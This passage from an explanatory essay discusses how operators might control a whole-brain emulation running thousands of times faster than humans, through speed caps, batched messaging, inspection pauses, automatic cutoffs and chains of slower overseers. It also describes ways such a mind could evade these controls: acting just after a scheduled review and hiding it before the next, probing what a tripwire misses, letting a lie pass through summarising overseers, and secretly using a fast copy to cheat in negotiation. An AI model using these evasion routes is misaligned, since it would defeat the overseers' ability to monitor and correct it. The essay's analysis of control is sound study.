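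One reader asked whether actions would also be ten million times faster, since motors take time to respond and signals can't travel faster than light. The objection is correct, and the videos illustrate it. To a mind fast enough to see people as statues, a robot's arm would look just as still, so the woman couldn't walk around a frozen crowd rearranging things.

She could still prepare, because people carry out their plans in physical steps that she could watch for subjective months. By the time someone reached a switch, she would have considered every response her equipment allowed. The picture is most accurate where the action is itself electronic, such as moving money or breaking into a computer, but it also applies to persuasion. At k = 1,000, a three-second remark would give her 50 subjective minutes to study it and draft several answers before the speaker finished.

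### Limiting the speed

A government could cap k by law. Sandberg doubts that controlling technology in general would work, but thinks regulators can impose speed limits in particular places, as some have proposed for stock markets. A cap of k = 10 would let a supervisor see the woman's work every ten subjective days instead of every few years. In a virtual world she wouldn't notice the difference, except that ordinary people would seem to answer her sooner. But anyone waiting for results would wait longer, since a project of 500 subjective years would take 50 outside years instead of six months.

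A speed cap looks hard to enforce. Inspectors could check a data centre's electricity use, because a faster mind needs more power, but that wouldn't show whether the centre was running one woman at k = 1,000 or 1,000 copies of her at k = 1. More efficient chips would also let a centre run a mind faster on the same power. Any company or country that ignored the cap would gain an advantage over those that obeyed it, so the cap would probably require international inspection of large computing sites.

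A narrower rule would limit how often a fast mind can act, but not how fast it thinks. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, each processing as a batch all the orders that arrived in a short interval. A trader who is a millisecond faster would then gain almost nothing. Courts, markets and negotiators could likewise accept one message per side per day. This would reduce the reward for quick reactions, but a mind at k = 1,000 would still have 2.7 subjective years to write each message.

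### Stopping for inspection

Operators could instead let her run fast and stop her at intervals to look at her work. If she works for a subjective time w between reviews, and each review takes an outside time a, her average speed-up is

w / (w/k + a),

which can never exceed w/a.

| Reviews | Average speed-up at k = 10,000 | Average speed-up at k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour after each subjective month | 680 | 730 |
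| One hour after each subjective year | 4,700 | 8,700 |
| One week after each subjective year | 52 | 52 |

Thorough reviews therefore take away most of the benefit of a very high k. The woman would experience nothing during the pauses, though her friends outside would get older. Her operators would lose a great deal, and an operator in a race would be tempted to skip or shorten some pauses. If she knew the schedule, she could also wait until just after one review to do anything she wanted to hide, then cover it up before the next. Unannounced reviews would make this harder.

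Automatic stops could cover the time between reviews. Sandberg mentions responses planned in advance that can start quickly when events move too fast for careful discussion. An operator might set the power to cut off whenever the uploaded mind opened a connection without permission. But like a circuit breaker, such a trigger can fail to detect some problems, and the uploaded mind might have subjective years to work out what it misses.

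### Overseers who can keep up

Another emulation could watch her at her own speed, which would close the control gap but take about twice as much computing. The goal gap would remain, because the overseer would drift away from the human world as fast as she did. At k = 10,000, the overseer would live through more than 800 subjective years in a month on the job.

The operators could replace overseers often, starting each from a recently saved copy and keeping each for one subjective month. New overseers would have to learn what had happened before they arrived, and the woman would know far more about the work than they did. They should also come from different people, since an overseer copied from the woman would find the same arguments persuasive. Overseers could also become a threat themselves, like the governors in Sandberg's empire, who can lead a revolt if they have enough power to put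 one down.

A chain of overseers would keep the speed gap at each step small. With the woman at k = 10,000, others could run at 1,000, 100 and 10, with the slowest reporting to a person. Her subjective year would last about 37 days for the first overseer, under four days for the second, nine hours for the third and 53 minutes for the human. Each could follow the next faster mind reasonably well, but a mistake or a lie would only have to go uncorrected through three summaries to reach the person as fact.

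### Slowing down to talk

When emulations of different speeds meet, Hanson expects the slower one to move temporarily to faster hardware. A biological human can't do that, so the woman has to slow down. In friendly conversation this works well, and she loses only outside time. In a negotiation, she could easily cheat while appearing to think at an ordinary pace. She could speak at k = 1 while a copy running at k = 10,000 listened in, spent a subjective day on every nine seconds of conversation, and sent her advice.

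Both sides could agree to talk on a machine that had no outside connection and had been inspected by a third party. Or the human could bring a fast adviser, as people now bring a lawyer to a dispute they don't understand. The adviser would have time to study every offer, but her client would have to judge at ordinary speed whether she was serving him well.
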